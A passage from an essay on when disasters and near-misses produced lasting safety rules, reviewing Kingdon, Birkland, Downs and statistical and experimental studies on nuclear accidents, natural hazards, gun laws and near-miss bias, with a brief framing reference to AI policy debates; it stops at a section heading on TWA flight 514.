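# When disasters and near-misses led to lasting safety rules, and when they did not

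## What a warning shot is and how an event becomes policy

A warning shot is an event that reveals a larger possible disaster while there is still time to prevent it. A reactor accident without a large release of radiation can be one, as can a disease outbreak or a failed terrorist plot. An event counts as a warning shot whether or not anyone heeds it. The term has become common in debates about artificial intelligence, where some people expect an early accident to bring safety rules and others doubt it. Older evidence on this question comes from fields such as nuclear power, medicine, aviation, oil shipping and natural hazards.

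That evidence is mixed. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no measurable harm to public health, yet it changed how the nuclear industry ran its plants. Efforts to prevent future pandemics remain limited even after COVID-19 killed millions of people.

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) qualifies this contrast by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It concluded that Three Mile Island had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over how to regulate spill cleanups. Nuclear politics was already highly polarised. But Birkland, a political scientist, studied political agendas and the policies they produced. Much of the change in the nuclear industry came from the regulator and from a body the industry set up to police itself, so counting statutes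 misses most of it.

### Terms and tests

A near-miss is an event that could have been a disaster but did little or no harm. Many warning shots are near-misses, but a disaster can also be a warning shot for a worse one, as COVID-19 is for a pandemic with a deadlier virus. A safety regime is a set of rules together with a public, private or international body that applies them.

A response to a warning shot is strong if it passes three tests: enforcement, aim and durability. Enforcement means the rule is binding or somebody enforces it in practice. A statute with inspectors passes this test, as does a private standard if a company that ignores it loses its insurance, but a pledge that nobody checks does not.

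Aim means that the rule addresses the danger that the event revealed. American disaster law shows that a generous response can still be badly aimed. Mitigation means measures that lessen the damage of a future disaster, such as stricter building codes. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) reports that between 1988 and mid-1996, federal spending on mitigation under the main grant programme was less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief. Relief has the force of law and helps the victims, but it doesn't make the next storm less dangerous. The National Flood Insurance Program is harder to judge. It requires communities to adopt building and planning standards in floodplains before owners can buy subsidised insurance, but the government sets the premiums artificially low, and in Birkland's view the subsidy has paid for development in places that flood.

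Durability means that the rule still works ten years later. Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) created in 1997 to get towns and businesses to prepare for disasters, did not last that long. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001, supporters credited the programme with limiting damage in Seattle. The Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective. Birkland thinks it was easy to end because it was the agency director's initiative, with no mandate from Congress, and because few local champions fought for it. The ten-year threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but by then most of the officials who wrote a rule have left and most of the public's interest in it has faded. For COVID-19, the ten years run until 2030, so any verdict on that response is provisional.

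### Two traps in the record

Selection bias can make warning shots seem more likely to produce lasting rules than they are, because people tend to remember events that had consequences, and events that led nowhere drop out of the histories. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 warning shots lead to lasting rules, and that historians write up 9 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Half of the 18 recorded events led to rules, so a reader would put the chance of a lasting response at 50 per cent when the true figure is 10 per cent.

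In the lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) showed pictures of six earthquakes, from Santa Barbara in 1925 to Northridge in 1994, and said that each had triggered a change in policy. He showed no hurricanes because, as far as he could tell, only Andrew, in 1992, had influenced state policy as much. Anyone who saw only the earthquakes would conclude that disasters reliably produce laws. This selection problem is worse for near-misses, because many never become public.

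The other trap is ignoring the counterfactual, meaning the policy that would probably have existed without the event. A law passed after an event may have been coming anyway. In his list of earthquake laws, Birkland matches two that California passed in 1986 to the Mexico City earthquake of 1985. That earthquake may have persuaded Californian legislators, but the state had been legislating on earthquakes, on and off, since 1933, and had passed a law for a Seismic Safety Commission in 1975. It seems at least as plausible that California would have passed something similar within a few years without it.

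The Exxon Valdez spill, by contrast, probably did cause legislation to pass. The idea was old, but the legislation had been stuck for fourteen years and was not obviously about to pass in the fifteenth. The useful evidence for whether an event caused a law is how far the proposal had got beforehand, whether it was still advancing, and what comparable places did without a disaster of their own. An event can also change a law's date or content without determining whether it passes.

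A study that covers only the two or three years after each disaster can also err in the opposite direction, by missing policies that come later. Birkland counts the US national programme on wind hazards, modelled on the country's earthquake programme, among the eventual results of Hurricane Andrew, but it was not created until 2004.

### The policy window

The best-known account of how events become policy is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon, an American political scientist, described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, because a statistic changes, a programme fails or a crisis strikes. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft proposals, criticise each other's, and over the years settle on a few that look workable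 and affordable. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and swings in the public mood.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a worked-out remedy and favourable politics coincide. It opens when something changes in the problem stream or the politics stream. Someone then has to join the three. Kingdon called the people or groups who do this by pushing a prepared remedy "policy entrepreneurs". If they are slow, the window closes, perhaps because officials feel they have dealt with the matter or because another crisis takes their attention.

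Specialists need years to work out a proposal, but the policy window may last only months. On Kingdon's account, an event therefore leads to law mainly where there is a ready remedy, meaning a specific law, standard or technology that somebody had worked out before the event. Two equally grave disasters can have opposite outcomes just because only one of them had a ready remedy.

American earthquake policy fits Kingdon's account rather well. Birkland traces the first ideas for a national policy to the Alaska earthquake of 1964, which also led to a very large study by the National Academy of Sciences. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 added pressure. In the mid-1970s, a catastrophic earthquake in China and some belief that prediction was becoming possible gave scientists an argument for more resources. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, and Senator Alan Cranston acted as policy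 entrepreneurs, and Congress passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977. The act came thirteen years after the first ideas, and no single earthquake opened the policy window. This supports Kingdon's view that prepared proposals are important and is some evidence against the popular view that one shock produces one law.

Politics can also keep the streams apart. *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a college textbook section, gives the example of American immigration reform, which gets plenty of attention but is debated in such partisan terms that no proposal is likely to win support from both parties.

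According to a student summary by Mowl, Kingdon also found that people referred to crises more often in fields that were less visible to the public and where the harm was concentrated, and he gave this as part of the reason crises move transport policy more than health policy. If that is right, shocks should matter most in technical fields that few people watch from day to day.

A run of strong laws that legislators invented from nothing in the weeks after an event would count against Kingdon's theory. So would a set of cases in which all the conditions were in place and nothing passed. But a historian who already knows whether a law passed can always find a window or a missing stream to explain the outcome. The theory can be tested only if the researcher establishes, without looking at the outcome, whether a remedy existed on the day before the event and whether the politics were favourable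 soon after it.

### Who takes up the event

Kingdon treated crises as one trigger among several, and Birkland then studied them in their own right. Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Officials and companies usually know more than the public about hazards in their own field and can choose how to present them. When everyone hears the news at about the same time, officials and companies lose that advantage for a while, and groups that want change get a hearing.

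In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, some of which work to expand the issue while others try to contain it. In his 2005 lecture, he expressed the theory as a model in which attention to a disaster depends on five things: media coverage, the damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, how many people mobilise to speak about it, and the tone they take towards existing policy.

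The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, which Birkland attributes to four differences. Seismologists and structural engineers formed a large professional community that pressed for a national programme, while hurricanes had only a small one. Nobody can warn a city of an earthquake, so people dread earthquakes more and have more reason to prepare, whereas hurricane forecasts let people leave. Large earthquakes have repeatedly struck California, while the effects of hurricanes are scattered across many places. Protection against earthquakes relies on engineering, while protection against hurricanes relies on land-use restrictions, which are generally unpopular.

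His comparison of testimony in Congress found that witnesses talked mostly about relief when discussing a specific earthquake, but mostly about the national hazard-reduction programme when discussing earthquakes in general. With hurricanes, they talked about relief in both cases. The disaster itself seems to have drawn attention to compensation, while people who worked on prevention professionally discussed it in the quiet periods. This is evidence against the idea that a disaster alone leads to prevention.

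Birkland predicts that, for a given amount of harm, an event will lead to law where an organised group exists that can use it. *Lessons of Disaster* adds that awareness turns into policy only under certain conditions, including media attention, salience for a large part of the public, advocacy groups, and existing policy ideas. The theory would be doubtful if fields without such groups produced strong laws about as often as fields with them. Hurricane Andrew is a partial counterexample, apparently because enough harm can make up for some lack of organisation. The professional community was small, but the hurricane did enormous damage in southern Florida and exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of the building code. Florida changed the code and its enforcement and created a catastrophe fund for insurance losses.

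The comparison is also confounded, because California had the engineers, the repeated earthquakes and a high capacity for putting lessons into practice all at once. Two hazards are too few to separate these causes. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry on focusing events, also acknowledges that the concept "remains underdeveloped" and that not every event works as a focusing event.

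### How attention fades

Policy windows close because attention fades. The economist Anthony Downs described this process before Kingdon did, arguing in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that most major domestic problems in the United States pass through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the pre-problem stage, the condition is bad, often worse than it will be later, but only experts and those who suffer from it care. A dramatic event then alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Next, people realise how much money a solution would take and what benefits large groups would have to give up. Public interest then gradually declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional attention and usually remains unsolved.

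Downs thought an issue goes through the cycle only if most people suffer much less from the problem than some minority does, the arrangements that cause the suffering also benefit a majority or a powerful few, and the problem is not exciting enough to hold the public's attention. He would therefore expect the weakest follow-through when an event hurts few people and the remedy would burden many. A warning shot that did no harm fits that description closely, since the people it would have hurt do not know who they are.

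Rebuilding after a disaster is the best time to make a town safer, but Birkland saw that residents and local officials concentrate on recovery and lose interest in mitigation once reconstruction is under way. Only the technical experts keep asking for mitigation.

Downs based his article on his own perception of the environmental issue and gathered no systematic data. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* and pointed out that Downs never made clear whether the public notices the costs before or after the government acts. Fading interest may prevent a response if the public notices the costs first, but if the government has already acted, the early enthusiasm has created agencies with staff, budgets and clients that remain after public attention moves on.

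To find out, they coded 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of organisations in the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. Activity was most concentrated in environmental policy, with 67 per cent of it in the 1970s (which in their data run to mid-1982). In the areas where they could make the comparison, activity was on average 66 per cent greater after the peak than before it. Replacement was also common after the first burst, as the government mostly reorganised what it had built and only sometimes abolished it. In commerce, which peaked in the 1930s, replacements rose from 38 per cent of events in that decade to 76 per cent in the next.

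The evidence is weaker than the average suggests. In transport, each decade before the 1960s peak accounted for 16 or 17 per cent of the activity, and the twelve and a half years after it accounted for 19 per cent. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that governments can rearrange organisations without changing policy. An agency that survives may do very little, so these figures are relevant to durability but hardly at all to enforcement.

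Still, they correct the pessimistic reading of Downs, who wrote that institutions founded at the height of interest almost always persist. Read fairly, he predicts that attention will fade after nearly every event and that what remains depends on what the government built before then. It would count against him if the public were still concerned ten years later about a costly problem that hurts only a minority, or if governments routinely abolished new agencies once interest fell. Project Impact shows that abolition does happen, at least to a programme with no statute behind it.

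### Long stability and sudden change

Downs wrote about the public, while the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wrote about institutions and the long periods in which nothing happens. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, takes its name from evolutionary biology. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, James True, Jones and Baumgartner start from the observation that policy usually stays the same or changes in small steps, but occasionally departs sharply from the past.

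The mechanism is feedback, which can be negative or positive. In negative feedback, the small group of agencies, legislators and firms that runs a field shares an understanding of it and resists pressure for change, much as a thermostat counteracts changes in temperature. In positive feedback, each change makes the next one easier. More attention to a field tends to bring more criticism, which damages what Baumgartner and Jones call the policy image, the common understanding of what a policy is for and whether it works. New participants then come in and find more to criticise. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones cite Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, as a case of dramatic change that no series of small steps can explain.

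This implies, as Kingdon's account does not, that the size of the response to a warning shot should bear little relation to the size of the event. The same accident may do nothing to a field whose policy image is sound and overturn one whose image has been deteriorating for years. The theory also implies that yearly changes in a policy will include many near zero and a few enormous ones, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would have. It would be weakened if rules tightened roughly in proportion to deaths or damage, or if large reforms occurred in fields where neither attention nor the policy image had shifted.

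Baumgartner and Jones can explain why a change was sudden, but it is hard to predict which event will set one off. At most, an observer can measure the policy image before an event, for instance by the tone of press coverage, and check whether events produce more change in fields where the image is deteriorating. In their theory, negative feedback should protect the new rules after a sudden change as it protected the old ones, but a later burst of attention can overturn them too. Something like this happened to disaster mitigation in the United States, where concern about terrorism after September 2001 overshadowed much of what FEMA had built in the 1990s.

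### The contest over what an event means

People often disagree about what an event was an example of, though all of these accounts assume that this is known. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) treats a crisis as the start of a framing contest, in which officials and their critics offer competing accounts of what happened, who was responsible and what should follow. Both sides have careers and policies to protect. Some call the event an unfortunate accident that requires no change. Others accept that it was grave but describe it as an attack on sound arrangements that deserve defending. Critics present it as proof that the arrangements had failed, and reform depends largely on whether the critics' account prevails.

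Birkland's lecture gives examples of how blame is assigned after a disaster. Competing explanations for the Exxon Valdez spill included an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. The hamburger chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers after its food poisoned customers, and the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor after one of its aircraft crashed. Each explanation implies its own remedy. If the spill happened because the captain was drunk, the remedy is to keep captains sober, and the tanker doesn't need to be redesigned.

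The key variable here is attribution, meaning whether those who must act agree about what caused the event. Boin and colleagues would expect strong law after events whose cause is hard to dispute and lies in policies the government could change. They would expect little after events whose meaning remains contested or that opponents of reform can blame on something else. Rapid reform while the main parties still disagreed about the cause would be evidence against their account. Circularity is again a problem, because researchers may infer from a reform's passage that the reformers' frame had won. A fair test would have to measure agreement separately, from inquiry reports or parliamentary debates, before the vote.

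In *From Crisis to Reform* (2022), Boin and 't Hart, who also co-wrote the 2009 article, wrote that empirical research gives little reason for optimism to people who believe that crises bring about change. They said the open question is why some crises lead to reform when so many do not.

The theories overlap enough that a single law can fit several of them. Their predictions differ most clearly for two kinds of event. The first is a disaster that kills many people and has an undisputed cause but no prepared remedy. Kingdon would expect the policy window to close before anyone had a workable bill, while Baumgartner and Jones would allow for a very large change if the disaster destroyed confidence in the existing arrangements. The second is an accident that harms nobody, in a field with a well-organised profession and a finished proposal. Kingdon and Birkland would both give the proposal a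 fair chance. Downs would expect the public to lose interest within months, and the proposal to survive only if somebody turned it into an institution before then.

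## Statistical studies of policy after disasters

One way to avoid the selection bias described above is to count every disaster in a database, including forgotten ones, and test whether policy changed more where disasters were worse. Few researchers have tried this, because it requires measuring policy in the same way in many places. Existing studies count different things as policy, which explains some of their disagreements.

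### Natural hazards in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test of the "disaster-reform hypothesis", which holds that frequent or severe disasters push governments to reduce the risk of the next one. It uses data from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations plan that governments adopted in 2005. Participating governments scored their own progress on 22 activities in areas such as early warning, education and preparedness, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). They reported in four rounds between 2007 and 2015. Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy change as the difference between a country's average score for 2007–2011 and its average for 2011–2015.

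The study took its disaster data from EM-DAT, an international database of natural hazard events that killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international aid. For each country, the study totalled the events, deaths, people affected and economic losses between 2007 and 2011, then divided each figure by the country's long-run average. A value of 2 for deaths means that natural hazards killed people at twice the usual rate. Comparing each country with its own past makes sense because a flood that would shock one country may be routine in another. The study repeated the analysis with averages over 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

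About three-quarters of the countries reported better policies in the second period and a fifth reported worse ones, but disasters did not explain which countries improved. Countries with worse disasters than usual tended to report slightly less improvement, but the relationship was very weak, and only six of the estimated slopes were statistically significant. The result changed little when Nohrstedt and colleagues accounted for national income, starting scores and the type of hazard.

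Results varied widely between countries. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both had economic losses several times their normal level. Chile reported the second-largest improvement, 0.85 points, while Japan reported no change, even though its losses included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. The largest improvement, 1.55 points, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual. This variation is consistent with Baumgartner and Jones's theory, in which the size of a response bears little relation to the size of the event.

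My main reservation is that officials assessed their own work and nobody outside checked it.

Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that governments had little reason to inflate their scores, because no money or penalty depended on them. They also compared the reports of Swaziland and Chile, the two countries whose scores improved most, with the research literature. This check could expose false improvements in those two countries, but it could not reveal a country that reformed without raising its score. For instance, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, a change the Hyogo scores were not designed to record.

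The timing also makes an effect harder to find because the disasters and the first set of scores cover the same years, 2007 to 2011. If a government suffered an earthquake in 2008 and reformed at once, its first score would already include part of the reform, and the measured improvement would be too small. A reform that took until 2016 would not appear at all. Nohrstedt and colleagues also excluded nine countries that had no recorded disasters in the period, so they could only compare countries that had more harm than usual with countries that had less.

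The researchers acknowledge that other variables could be hiding a relationship, that the scores provide little information about local policy, and that better scores may not mean fewer deaths. The study therefore cannot rule out that some disasters caused reform. But its results make it hard to believe that disasters usually do, because a strong and general effect would probably have shown up even in data this rough.

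### Mass shootings and American gun laws

The effect of disasters on policy can be tested more precisely with American gun laws, because state legislatures record every bill. For *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin collected more than 20,000 gun bills and about 3,000 enacted laws from the fifty states between 1989 and 2014. They asked whether a state's legislature behaved differently in the year after a mass shooting there than it did in other years, and than other states' legislatures did in the same year.

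A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15 per cent. Mass shootings account for well under 1 per cent of American gun deaths, so they prompt far more bills per death than ordinary homicides. Birkland's account of focusing events would predict this.

The laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republican control, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant change in the laws enacted where Democrats were in control. Some legislators conclude that the shooter should never have had a gun, and others that an armed bystander could have stopped him. This fits Boin and colleagues' idea of a framing contest, except that each side can win in the states it controls.

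This design separates cause from coincidence better than the cross-country one, since which state has a mass shooting in a given year is largely a matter of chance. But it gives every law equal weight, so a minor change to permit fees counts as much as a ban on a class of weapons. It also misses laws that take several years to pass. A shooting that makes national news may prompt bills in many states at once, in which case comparing states would understate its effect. The lack of a significant result in Democratic states does not rule out a response in individual states. Connecticut, for example, tightened its gun laws considerably in 2013, a few months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School.

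### What voters reward

Elections may explain part of the weak response to natural hazards. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage.

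A president who wants votes therefore has reason to wait for a disaster and then pay generously. This incentive fits Birkland's figures on how little the federal government spent on mitigation. It also suggests that a disaster can increase public spending without leading to a response that passes the test of aim.

The government does not distribute relief or preparedness money at random, and presidents may send relief to places where they expect to gain votes anyway. Healy and Malhotra followed the same counties across elections, which accounts for fixed differences between counties but not for everything that changed over time. They also cannot distinguish voters who do not value preparedness from those who never hear about it and might reward it if they did. The 15-dollar figure is an average for the projects the government funded in those years, and returns would probably fall if it funded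 many more. The study measures votes, so it shows politicians' incentives but not how far they act on them.

### Reactor building after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Governments agreed on new treaties about nuclear accidents in response, but researchers using statistics have mostly studied whether countries kept building reactors. A halt in construction, although not a safety rule, is a large response that they can measure consistently across several decades.

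In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) studied the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear power plant. Fifteen were democracies in 1985, and they had 294 of the 363 reactors then operating. After allowing for each country's trend, Makarin and colleagues found that the average democracy added about one fewer reactor a year after Chernobyl than before. In the other countries, the fall was about 0.3 reactors a year. These estimates compare the years before and after 1986, so they may include the effects of other changes around then, such as the collapse of the oil price.

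They suspect that fossil-fuel interests used the Chernobyl accident against nuclear power, a competitor. They linked data on campaign donations to records of about 37,000 votes and absences by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Members who received more fossil-fuel money were less likely than others to vote for nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before, and the change came mostly in close votes. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising also printed more anti-nuclear articles after the accident, although the companies did not buy more advertising.

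The evidence that the industry gave more money is weaker. Makarin and colleagues estimate that donations from fossil-fuel firms rose by about 40 per cent relative to other firms in the 1986 election cycle, but the increase is significant only at the 10 per cent level and disappears when they include only firms that donated. Donors may also have favoured politicians who were already turning against nuclear power.

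The British comparison is cleaner. After Chernobyl, Labour MPs sponsored by miners' unions each made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month, while the average for all MPs was 0.02. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. But Parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters, so the speeches are evidence that an interest group used the disaster, not that it changed policy.

Makarin and colleagues also argue that the halt led democracies to keep old reactors running past their planned retirement. The average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to other countries. Using records of past incidents, they predict a higher risk of accidents from these older designs, but they do not show that more accidents happened. If this prediction is right, the halt stopped safer reactors from being built and prolonged the use of less safe ones.

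The other harm is air pollution from the fossil fuels that nuclear power would have replaced. Satellite data for 2001 to 2020 indicate that air in nearby cities became cleaner after a nuclear plant opened. Makarin and colleagues estimate that this saved 816,058 years of life per plant, multiply that by the 389 plants they think Chernobyl prevented, and get a loss of 318 million life years. They warn against taking this figure literally. It is probably too high, because the 389 comes from a regression that counts reactors, while the pollution estimate is for whole plants, which often have several reactors. The calculation also assumes that without Chernobyl, reactor numbers would have kept growing at the earlier pace for 38 years.

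*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) examines how much reactor capacity 31 countries started to build each year from 1965 to 2009, allowing for energy consumption and the previous year's starts. Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on construction starts worldwide, but Chernobyl clearly reduced them. Starts had already been falling since 1977, and allowing for a general downward trend shrank the estimated effect of Chernobyl by about a third, though it remained statistically significant.

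For the United States she found the reverse, with a very large negative effect from Three Mile Island and no detectable effect from Chernobyl. This seems to contradict Makarin and colleagues, whose graph shows the number of American reactors climbing until the mid-1980s and then levelling off. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) took that pattern to mean that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States.

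The contradiction probably comes from counting different things. Reactors take years to build, so most that opened in the early 1980s were begun before Three Mile Island. After the accident, American utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders and started no new reactors for about thirty years. By 1986 the number of unfinished reactors was falling, and the number in operation would soon have levelled off even without Chernobyl. Construction starts are the better guide to when utilities stopped wanting reactors, but they don't reflect delays to plants already under construction. Another version of Makarin and colleagues' paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributed the slowdown mainly to longer delays in democracies. Chernobyl could have contributed to such delays even where nobody was starting new reactors.

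To estimate how long each accident's effect lasted, Csereklyei ran 30,504 regressions for every country with different durations, kept the best fit, and then tested the effects on the same data. This is a serious weakness because it makes the results look more certain than they are. The method also produced some implausible results, such as a lasting effect on China from a 1969 accident at the Lucens reactor in Switzerland, and she advises caution herself. Since she treated all the accidents alike, the contrast between Chernobyl and Three Mile Island is more believable than the size of either effect. But that contrast is not settled either, because a 2012 study by Fuhrmann, which she cites, found that both accidents reduced construction.

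Csereklyei's country estimates also do not divide neatly between democracies and autocracies. Among democracies, the negative effect of Chernobyl ended by 1999 in India and never appeared in Japan. It lasted until the end of her data in Mexico and South Africa, which Makarin and colleagues class as non-democracies. Csereklyei points to energy security, since countries that must import their fuel have more reason to keep building reactors. In the other version of their paper, Makarin and colleagues found that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil-fuel reserves were large. They read this as a sign of lobbying, but a country with plenty of coal or gas can also abandon nuclear power more cheaply.

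Voters may have mattered as much as donors. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compared Swedish municipalities that received different amounts of radioactive caesium from Chernobyl. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, it found that people in the more contaminated areas were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Rain and wind largely determined where the fallout landed, so this is fairly good evidence that exposure changed votes. The shift in votes did not immediately change policy. Csereklyei notes that the government resisted strong public pressure to speed up its existing plan to phase out nuclear power.

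### Why a null average can hide large effects

A few strong responses would barely move the average in a study like that of Nohrstedt and colleagues. In an invented example, 42 countries have worse disasters than usual and another 42 do not. In three countries in the first group, the disaster causes a major reform that raises the policy score by one point. In the other 39, it has no effect. The first group's average score rises by 3/42, or about 0.07 points.

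Scores also change for reasons unrelated to disasters. If the standard deviation of those changes is 0.45 points, which is typical of the income groups in the real data, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is 0.45 × √(1/42 + 1/42), or about 0.10. The effect of the three reforms is smaller than this standard error, so a researcher would most likely report no association, even though three countries had reformed because of a disaster.

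Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a researcher scored each gun law that tightened restrictions as plus one and each that loosened them as minus one, strong reactions in different states could add up to nearly zero. Luca and colleagues found a pattern only because they separated the laws by direction and the legislatures by party.

A null average is equally consistent with no large effects in any country. Some country will always have the highest score, even if disasters have no effect, and Chile might have improved without its disasters. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to sort cases by conditions recorded before the event, as Luca and colleagues did with party control. Nohrstedt and colleagues sorted countries by income and type of hazard, but the Hyogo data do not show whether a remedy was ready before each disaster or whether an organised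 group was pressing for it.

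## Near-misses in experiments and in practice

Statistical studies of disasters count events that killed people or did damage, so they include few near-misses. Most of what researchers know about near-misses comes from psychology experiments and from a few fields, especially aviation, that collect reports of accidents that almost happened.

### Two readings of a lucky escape

People can take a near-miss as proof that the system is weak, because one safeguard failed, or that it works, because nothing terrible happened. The correct reading depends on what prevented the disaster.

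Suppose a rocket explodes only if a seal leaks while the wind is from the north, and the wind is from the north half the time. The engineers think the seal is equally likely to be a good one, which leaks on 1 launch in 100, or a poor one, which leaks on 1 in 10. They should put the chance of an explosion on the next launch at 2.75 per cent. After a launch with no leak, they should lower that to about 2.6 per cent. But if the seal leaks while the wind is from the south, it is ten times as likely to be poor as good, and they should raise their estimate to about 4.6 per cent. Engineers who record that launch as an ordinary success will lower their estimate instead of raising it.

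A near-miss is sometimes reassuring for good reason. If a backup seal had saved the rocket when the engineers had doubted it would work, they would have had some reason to trust it more. But it is a mistake to credit the system for an escape that was due to luck. Official statistics can contain the same error. Barr (2010), writing about human spaceflight, pointed out that a simple record of successes and failures can make a programme with several near-misses look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single failure.

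### The experiments

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested whether people make this mistake. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. Short of time, the manager had skipped an independent review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the ending varied. The mission succeeded in one version and failed in another. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be aligned favorably with the Sun.

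Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager whose mission failed. Since the managers made identical decisions, the ratings must have reflected the outcome. According to PsyPost, other researchers found a similar pattern when participants read about pilots taking off into the same weather. Participants rated pilots who had a close call much like those who had no trouble, and rated those who crashed as worse decision-makers.

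Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near-misses change what people do. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive it when a storm threatened. Everyone saw the same estimates of how often driving in a storm would damage the wheels, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people with near-miss information felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They reached this conclusion after considering the objection that surviving several storms is evidence that storms are less dangerous than the estimates suggest. If they are right, repeating the statistics to these people would do little good.

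For *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) recruited members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. Newswise reported that people in both groups who had escaped a hurricane by chance chose less insurance than those who had not, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate. Professional knowledge of risk evidently did not remove the effect, which matters for governments because they rely on such experts.

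The effect of a near-miss also depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes "resilient" near-misses, which people interpret as disasters that did not happen, from "vulnerable" ones, which they interpret as disasters that almost happened. For example, a storm that leaves a street unmarked suggests resilience, while one that drops a tree on an empty car suggests vulnerability. In experiments about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm, resilient near-misses made people take more risks, but signs of vulnerability counteracted this effect.

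Optimism seems to be part of the reason people take fewer precautions after a harmless near-miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane after reading about a harmless near-miss than after reading about one with visible bad effects or about none at all. The harmless near-miss made them more optimistic but did not change their general willingness to take risks.

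### From individuals to governments

These results show how individuals tend to interpret a near-miss without guidance from others, but they are weaker evidence about governments. Most participants faced an invented hazard, decided within minutes and had little to lose. Governments decide over months, and the people involved disagree and may have an interest in a particular interpretation. In *Close encounters*, Dillon says that researchers still need to find out which view prevails when some members of a group have had resilient near-misses and others vulnerable ones.

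Actual behaviour does not always match the experiments. Dow and Cutter studied responses to two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave.

Records from real organisations support the experiments better. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that American airlines between 1990 and 2007 became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses without clear signs of danger. Design World reported on a related study of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more near-misses as such when its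 leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Both studies are observational, but they suggest that organisations share the bias and that managers can reduce it.

Tinsley has written that near-misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. Selection bias affects this evidence too because, as the risk-communication consultant Sandman notes, nobody catalogues the near-misses that were not followed by an accident. A missed warning also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. An agency that treated every anomaly as the start of a catastrophe would soon exhaust its staff, so it needs some way to sort anomalies.

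### TWA flight 514

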